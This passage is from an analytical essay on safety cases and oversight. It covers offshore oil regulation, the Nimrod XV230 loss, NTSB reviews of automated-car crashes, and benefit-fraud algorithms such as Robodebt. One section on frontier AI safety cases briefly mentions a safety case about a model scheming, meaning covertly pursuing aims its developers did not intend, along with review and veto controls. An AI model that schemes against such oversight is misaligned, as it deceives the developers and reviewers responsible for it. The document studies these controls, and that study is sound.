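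In a sample that HSE analysed, about 10% of the notes led to a tangible safety improvement, and operators answered the rest with clarifications or extra information. But some of the improvements were substantial. One floating platform got six new mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risks to people on board were tolerable, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK.

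HSE concluded that the regime was having a positive effect and saw evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. That evidence came from calculations in a limited number of the safety cases, so it is weaker than a fall in accidents would be. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. The effect of the regulations is therefore hard to separate from the shock of the disaster. HSE estimated the cost to the industry by the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

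### The Nimrod's safety case

RAF Nimrods, patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, had circled over Piper Alpha in 1988 to help coordinate the rescue. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. Escaped fuel had touched a very hot pipe low in the fuselage, in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. XV230 had a completed safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had made compulsory for military aircraft in 2002.

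The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Three organisations produced it: BAE Systems, the manufacturer, listed and assessed the hazards; the ministry's Nimrod project team dealt with those that remained; and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage that the London Review of Books quotes in *Normalisation of deviance*.

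BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but at the handover meetings it gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. One of the open hazards, H73, was the risk of fire from the hot pipe. The project team later classed it as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that an aircraft that had flown successfully for thirty years must be safe anyway, so the safety case became a matter of filling in paperwork.

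The ministry's standard kept much the same definition of a safety case as the offshore industry, asking for "a compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system was safe for its intended use and surroundings. But the ministry largely lacked the arrangements that had made offshore safety cases effective. HSE did not own oil platforms and could stop one from operating, whereas the Nimrod project team ordered, paid for and accepted its own safety case, at a time when the defence logistics organisation was under orders to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The team also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case; QinetiQ had the title but did not do the job. In a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described a ministry culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

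The Nimrod safety case also lacked knowledge of the actual aircraft. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write the case, and that very few knew it existed. People who maintained the aircraft could have told those writing the case about the Nimrods' history of fuel leaks, which went back to the 1970s, and about the hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the case was still in progress. Military safety cases for old aircraft generally described them as designed, without allowing for decades of wear and modification.

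The Nimrod's age is only a partial excuse. HSE's first task was also to assess installations already in operation, and its questions led the owners to change them. The Nimrod lacked an outsider with the knowledge to ask such questions and the power to insist on an answer.

Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, and his 2001 report criticised the railway's safety cases for several of the faults later found in the Nimrod case. They tended to be bureaucratic, their owners relied too heavily on outside consultants, and auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. These criticisms had been public for more than three years when the Nimrod case was finished. Under Dolowitz and Marsh's classification, the military's adoption of the safety case was an incomplete transfer, and what was left out included the warning from the railway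 inquiry.

### The case for keeping them

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he told the nuclear engineers were invaluable when used properly. He had concluded in 2009 that a Nimrod safety case drawn up with skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. This is a strong defence because the evidence was there to find. The pipe and the fuel were in the same part of the aircraft, and that part had no fire suppression.

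Haddon-Cave recommended short safety cases, written in-house with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers, and kept up to date throughout the life of the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would set out to manage a danger instead of proving that the aircraft was safe. The ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority but, as Feakins and colleagues note, rejected the idea of risk cases. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own the risk case. This fits poorly with Cullen's scheme, because a regulator may find it harder to challenge its own document than one submitted by an operator for judgement.

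The offshore regime has drifted towards the kind of paperwork that Cullen criticised on the railways. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that an offshore safety case can run to 800 or 1,000 pages and that people who work on the platforms get little use from it. The number of regulations had grown from 17 to 41. Once the regulator has accepted a case, it can comment only on material changes or on an operator's failure to follow its own document. Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy, ask whether safety cases mainly keep consultants in well-paid jobs. They still want to keep the regime because they think writing a safety case during design reduces the risk of a major accident, and they suggest a shorter version for the workforce. Other governments seem to have agreed that the regime is valuable, since the European Union required safety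 cases for offshore oil and gas across its member states after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

A sceptic could fairly complain that defenders blame every failure on a badly written safety case, so that no accident ever counts against the method. HSE's early evaluation only partly answers this. It shows that assessors' questions led to new mooring lines and extra fire protection, which is better evidence than managers' opinions, but it cannot show how many lives these changes saved.

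### Safety cases for advanced AI

Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI models grew quickly after 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, made them a research topic. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published one for Gemini 2.5 on the risk that the model might scheme, or covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend. In September 2026 OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous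 as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one step in that process. In one published template, evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument linking the two. In the warehouse example, this would mean handing over the 500 test results without explaining why the tests resemble ordinary work.

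Feakins and colleagues also question a suggestion by other researchers that arguments about a company's culture matter mainly for less capable systems. The Nimrod case supports them, since the pipe was dangerous for decades and the organisations involved failed to notice. Ibrahim Habli, one of Feakins's co-authors, had earlier warned with a colleague at the University of York that diagrams of a safety argument can create an "illusion of truth", a phrase Haddon-Cave quoted to the nuclear engineers. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further and argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, so developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should itself involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

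*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI guidelines that answer some of the Nimrod findings fairly directly. Someone who did not write the safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research leader then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims, and the company must have a plan for pausing training if a new problem undermines the argument. A person who has to write down objections must at least read the argument, which QinetiQ's staff did not do. The company also writes the case itself, as Haddon-Cave recommended, instead of leaving it to a contractor.

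The reviewers with a veto, however, all work for the company that wants to train the model, much as the Nimrod project team worked for the ministry that wanted to fly the aircraft. Understanding the equipment is also harder for AI developers than it was for the RAF. Engineers at Kinloss knew things about the Nimrod that nobody asked them about, but nobody may have such knowledge of a new AI model because, as OpenAI acknowledges, new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

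Knowledge is also divided between the companies that build models and those that use them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants a coding assistant based on Gemini 2.5 to help write software for robots that share a workspace with people. Its safety team already has an accepted safety case for code written by humans and must work out what the AI changes. The company's engineers know the robots but have to take much about the model on trust, while Google DeepMind's researchers know the model but have never seen the robots. A factory regulator would need an argument that combines both kinds of knowledge, which neither company could write alone.

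US lawmakers have so far required less than a safety case. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's choices in applying its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. These evaluators would come closer than a visiting auditor to combining the independence and inside knowledge that the Nimrod's safety case lacked, provided that someone has to act on their findings.

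*Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic draft that would let the government block the launch of a model if it found that the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Offshore operators had to persuade HSE that their operations were safe before they could work in British waters. Under the draft, a developer with an unconvincing safety case could still release its model unless the government established that the risk was that large.

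## Inattentive drivers and one investigator for all transport

A safety case for a car that steers itself under a driver's supervision has to include the claim that the driver will be watching the road when the car makes a mistake. But people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and accident investigators had documented this in aircraft and ships long before carmakers sold automated steering. In the United States, one organisation investigated both those earlier accidents and the first fatal crashes of automated cars, so this lesson could move between industries more easily than most.

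### Autopilots in the air and at sea

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising over the Pacific towards Los Angeles when one of its four engines lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, but the captain, preoccupied with the engine and the falling airspeed, did not notice that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its ability to correct. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. Two people were seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US investigator of transport accidents, concluded in 1986 that the captain had failed to monitor his instruments properly and had relied too much on the autopilot.

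Ten years later the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the autopilot had steered by estimated positions ever since. The officers on watch trusted the automated display and missed several signs that it was wrong. The NTSB again named overreliance on automation as a cause.

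Psychologists call this automation complacency, meaning that someone pays too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. NASA's incident reporting system already had a definition of complacency in 1976. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation accidents, simulated industrial monitoring and the 1995 grounding. It also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Better software can therefore make a driver worse at supervising the car, because if it makes a mistake every few months instead of every ten minutes, she learns that she can safely look away.

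### An investigator that cannot give orders

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 and in 1974 made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it often has to criticise. It investigates aviation, shipping, rail, road and pipeline accidents. Its investigators establish what happened, and its board members vote on a probable cause and on recommendations. They do not assign blame or liability, and the law bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's reports as evidence. A company whose product was involved in the accident can take part in the fact-finding, as Tesla did in the first case below.

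The board can address a recommendation to anyone but cannot make anyone follow it. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations within 90 days and may refuse them. Companies do not have to answer, whereas England's health investigator can require a written reply.

On roads, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and can force recalls, while the states regulate drivers. Because the investigator is separate from these regulators, it can name their decisions among the causes of an accident. But although the investigator understands the accident best, it can't make changes itself and has to persuade the regulators to act.

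### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a combination of cruise control and automatic steering. Engineers class such systems as Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

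According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed Autopilot or the car's emergency braking to recognise crossing traffic. The road was straight, and each driver could have seen the other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla's driver did not brake or steer. He had last touched the controls nearly two minutes earlier, to raise the cruising speed.

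The car monitored the driver's attention by detecting slight movements of the steering wheel. At highway speeds it could wait between one and five minutes before warning him. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. Each time he responded just enough to keep Autopilot on. The NTSB concluded that wheel movement was a poor measure of attention, since driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. The owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the car let this driver use it on roads without them.

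The board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long. The investigators inferred the overreliance from how he used the system during the trip, and they could not establish what he was doing in the last seconds before the crash.

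NHTSA investigated the same crash and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The two agencies' conclusions are compatible because NHTSA had examined whether the car worked as Tesla designed it, while the NTSB had examined whether the design suited the way people behave. Aircraft makers had learned from hard experience to consider the second question. Board member Christopher Hart wrote in a statement attached to the NTSB report that they had at first automated things because they could, and had only later begun designing for the joint performance of pilot and machine. He also objected to the name "Autopilot", arguing that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, but members of the public may not. He hoped that carmakers would learn from aviation. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, joined the statement.

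The NTSB came to the case late. Tesla told NHTSA about the crash, and the NTSB learned the circumstances only when NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 June. The NTSB's team set out on 13 July, more than two months after the crash. Investigators needed Tesla's own software to get at the car's data, because no commercial tool could read it.

### Tempe, 2018

Uber's self-driving car division was testing modified Volvos on public roads in Arizona. Each carried one operator, an employee who had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car detected her with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

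| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
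| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second pause before any braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
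| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took over | Turned the wheel |
| 0 | | Hit the woman at 39 mph; braked 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded that object's earlier positions. Without that history, it could not work out that the woman it was tracking was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a marked crossing. Operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training included practice with them.

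Uber had added the one-second pause because the software raised many false alarms and might otherwise have braked violently when there was no danger. The car gave the operator no warning during the pause. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and it did not try to reduce the force of an unavoidable one. The design therefore relied on the operator when she had the least time to react.

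The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Tests found drugs in the pedestrian's blood that may have impaired her judgement.

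The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but most of its findings concerned the company. Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, to avoid radar interference and conflicting commands to the brakes. When Volvo simulated the crash with its systems on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the others. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the inward-facing cameras, although their few checks had caught 18 operators using phones in less than a year. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

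Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A reader of the court record alone would learn that one employee broke the rules. The NTSB's account also explains why a company should expect some employees to do so, and that explanation is what other companies and regulators can use.

After the fatal crash, Uber returned to two people per car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also hired someone with long experience of safety management in aviation to run its operational safety team. In this case, aviation's knowledge reached a car developer when one person changed jobs.

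### What happened to the recommendations

The two investigations produced thirteen new recommendations. The table shows what became of the main ones.

| Recommendation | Sent to | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent drivers from using automation in conditions it was not designed for (2017) | Six carmakers, including Tesla | Five had replied by early 2020; Tesla had not |
| Measure the driver's attention more effectively (2017) | The same six | Most sent plans, and in 2019 the NTSB rated the overall response acceptable |
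| Check that carmakers have built in those limits (2017) | NHTSA | The NTSB judged NHTSA's answer unacceptable |
| Define the crash data that automated cars must record (2017) | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | The NTSB asked for recording requirements again in 2026 |
| Require reports of crashes and of miles driven with automation on (2017) | NHTSA | Partly adopted in 2021, for crashes only |
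| Make companies that test automated cars submit safety assessments, and evaluate them (2019) | NHTSA | NHTSA left submission voluntary |

The board also asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, the kind of programme that Dutch hospitals had borrowed from aviation. Uber expected the work to take until 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the division.

Arizona had done little to oversee the tests. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's self-driving oversight committee met only twice and that officials had collected no safety information from the companies. The NTSB recommended that the state require each developer to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit.

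Two of the thirteen recommendations were requests to pass the lesson on. The board asked two carmakers' associations to tell their members about limiting automation to suitable conditions, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to inform every state about the Tempe accident. Such requests take the recipient almost no effort and can reach organisations that had no part in the accident. All of them went to bodies concerned with roads.

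### NHTSA's crash reporting order and the Tesla recall

In June 2021, almost four years after the NTSB's recommendation on crash reports, NHTSA issued a standing general order requiring companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. In 2025 NHTSA extended this deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a car was towed away.

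The order let the regulator learn of crashes without relying on news coverage or voluntary disclosure by carmakers, but the data are hard to interpret. Companies do not have to report how many miles people drive with the systems on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. Some carmakers receive data from their cars automatically, while others may hear of a crash only from a customer's complaint, so a company with better information can appear to have worse cars. Hospital managers in England faced a similar problem when they tried to judge safety by counting incident reports.

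NHTSA's position on driver attention also changed. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to make sure drivers paid attention when using Autopilot, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, and the remedy was a software update with more warnings. Even so, the recall treated inadequate driver monitoring as a safety problem in the car, which NHTSA had not done after Williston. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked.

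The problem persisted with better equipment. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on some highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead, a more direct measure than steering-wheel movement. In 2024 two Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers both crashes. Three people died in total, according to Shepardson's Reuters report on the board's meeting of 31 March 2026. The board found that Ford's monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction and that Ford let drivers use the system at excessive speeds. The Philadelphia crash is a weaker example of inattention because the NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the driver.

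The NTSB recommended stronger federal performance standards for these systems, better monitoring of drivers, and requirements to record crash data. Board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership". AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". NHTSA, which can enforce changes, was still investigating BlueCruise separately, according to ArcaMax.

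In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Claims Journal notes that 17 of them were from that year. By then, NHTSA was also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires an attentive driver. One inquiry concerned traffic violations and the other concerned the system's performance in poor visibility.

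The government's new rules mostly concern cars that need no supervisor. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes work on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the Department of Transportation has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Removing the driver solves the problem of inattention if the software can handle everything the driver was there to catch, but the millions of Level 2 cars already on the road will still need attentive drivers.

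### Whether the lesson left transport

Regulators outside transport have adopted a similar idea. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that covers AI across many sectors, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems are those in the categories that carry the Act's heavier duties. Providers must enable the people in charge to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls "automation bias". The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had the same wording.

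Medical regulators have issued similar guidance. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform as a team, not just on the model in isolation. Hart had made almost the same point about cars in 2017. In 2022 the FDA's guidance on software that supports clinical decisions warned that clinicians may rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially when short of time.

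These texts appeared after the Williston and Tempe crashes, but that is weak evidence that the crashes influenced them. Neither Article 14 nor the ten principles mention a road accident or the NTSB. The vocabulary suggests a different source, the idea of automation bias, which psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed in the 1990s, partly through experiments with pilots in flight simulators. Researchers in medicine later took it up. The NTSB's reports on the two crashes refer to overreliance and complacency. Most likely, lawmakers, medical regulators and crash investigators all drew on the same research, much of it from aviation. By Wolman's definition, there may have been no transfer from road safety.

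Complacency is a failure to monitor, as when the Tempe operator looked at her phone, whereas automation bias is a failure to question, as when a doctor reads an AI's diagnosis carefully and accepts it against her better judgement. An eye-tracking camera can detect the first failure but not the second, so a hospital regulator that copied this remedy from cars would probably achieve little. A loan officer reviewing an AI's recommendation also has minutes or days, while the Tempe operator had only seconds.

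The crashes could have added evidence about remedies to the Act. Article 14 relies a good deal on awareness. The Tempe operator had completed at least three weeks of training, knew the route and worked under a ban on phones, yet she watched a television show. The NTSB therefore recommended measures that do not depend on the supervisor's good intentions, such as limits on where the system will operate and company checks on what operators do. Airport security has a comparable check on its screeners, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could do the same with scans that carry deliberately wrong AI readings.

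Most of the AI Act, including its rules on oversight, also does not apply directly to cars, which supplied much of this evidence. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle approval law, although the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The NTSB's mandate covers only transport, so it had no reason to write to a medical or financial regulator about Tempe, and no similar body covers hospitals, lenders and public offices together. Some people now want an investigator like the NTSB for AI companies.

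## Benefit fraud algorithms: the same failure in three countries

Benefit agencies have no counterpart to the NTSB. When an agency wrongly accuses people of fraud because of its software, the first outsider to find out why may be an ombudsman, a judge or a journalist, none of whom has a duty to tell benefit agencies elsewhere. During the 2010s, agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands made much the same mistake. They used software to flag people who might have been overpaid, treated the flags as close to proof, and left those people to show that the flags were wrong. Staff either did not check the results or checked them using the same faulty assumption.

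Most of this software was simple. Michigan's and Australia's systems compared official records using fixed rules, and the Dutch student finance agency ranked students on three criteria. If Rose is right that simple programmes transfer most easily, a warning about these systems should have been easy to pass on, because their arithmetic is easy to follow.

### Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. GovTech reports that between 1 October 2013 and 7 August 2015 the system did this without any human backup, in cases that went back as far as 2007. It flagged 53,633 cases. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), state officials rechecked some of them in 2016 and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

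The agency then reviewed every case that claimants had not already appealed. It announced the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fraud allegations from this period concerned 49,910 people, and the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Investigators made fewer mistakes than the computer, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The agency said most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Wage and payment records cannot show intent, so a system that uses only those records has little basis for finding fraud.

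An earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reported that in 72% of the reversed cases that staff had handled, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Suppose a worker earned $5,200 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. Her wages average $400 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked throughout her claim and hidden the income. An investigator who accepts the $400 figure will make the same mistake as the computer.

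The US Department of Labor later disallowed the use of averaged earnings to establish that someone had worked while claiming benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency then reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers were often slow to do this, so missing evidence now counted in the claimant's favour. The agency's director was still citing the 93% error rate in a December 2023 letter about the $78 million system that was to replace MiDAS (Dale, 2023).

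### Robodebt

In July 2015, a month before Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings, Australia's Department of Human Services started the programme that became known as Robodebt. Human Services ran Centrelink, the office that pays benefits, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy.

Human Services had long compared the earnings people reported to Centrelink with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, describes the old method. The comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They contacted the person and could use legal powers to get details from employers. For 2016–17 the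 department planned about 783,000 reviews and stopped using those powers.

The new process had four steps.

1. The department compared a person's earnings in tax office records with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, it wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the tax office's total, the software divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the employment period, which was often the whole financial year.
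4. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the person's benefit in a given fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. The department demanded the money back, often with a 10% fee.

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, because the aim was to support people when they had little or nothing. The department used income averaging far more often than a fallback for missing information would imply. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact. Designers had also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to go online. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence), published her report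 in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted her overview.

### How averaging creates a debt

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had worked full-time from July to December, the first half of Australia's financial year. She then stopped working to study and claimed a student benefit. The example below follows the same pattern, with invented sums and a simplified income test. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $400.

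| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None claimed | $300 |

The student earned 13 × $1,600 = $20,800 in the year, an average of $800 a fortnight. The software applies that average to January to June, which puts her $400 a fortnight over the limit and reduces her benefit by $200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights it calculates an overpayment of $2,600, and a 10% fee brings the demand to $2,860. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging has moved money she earned before she claimed into months when she had no income.

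Averaging can also hide a real debt. Suppose someone claims all year, earns $800 every other fortnight and reports none of it. The true overpayment is 13 × $200 = $2,600, but the average income is $400 a fortnight, which is the limit, so the software finds no debt. Glenn noted that averaging had favoured some people and overcharged others. He asked Human Services how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and the department said it had not modelled this.

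Glenn's cases include people in a similar position to the student. One woman left a job in November 2010, but the system spread her pay over the whole financial year, and she received a demand for $5,874.53. A casual security guard confirmed his yearly total because it was correct, and got a debt of $3,777.43. His former employer had closed, so he could not get the payslips Centrelink asked for. Both debts eventually fell to zero.

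These people were typical. Peter Whiteford's article in The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, summarises an analysis he wrote for the Commission. Among people with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to 5–10% on parenting payments.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, and in 2020 it promised refunds. A first class-action settlement in 2021 cost it A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and in June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The second settlement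 also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

The Royal Commission's evidence shows how the knowledge that averaging could not lawfully prove a debt moved through the Australian government.

| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law |
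| February 2015 | The two responsible ministers | They received a brief noting that the plan would need new legislation |
| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee | It approved a proposal that omitted averaging and stated that no legislation was needed |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service | It wrote to the minister about the inaccurate debts that averaging produced |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman | He received the 2014 advice, with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process |
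| By mid-2018 | Members of the appeals tribunal | They had set aside several debts because averaging alone proved nothing |
| August 2018 | Social Services | It received a draft opinion from outside solicitors that averaging was not permissible, and never had it finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | He advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt |

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. By then its lawyers had known about the legal problem for about five years. The tribunal's decisions might have made the problem more widely known, but the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. Human Services corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings.

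The Ombudsman was a respected source, and his false assurance about the debts reached more people than any of the accurate warnings had. Glenn reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". He did not question whether the law allowed averaging, but he was careful about the limits of his claim and recommended testing a sizeable sample of debts. Ministers and officials nevertheless used his report for more than two years to answer journalists, academics and a Senate committee.

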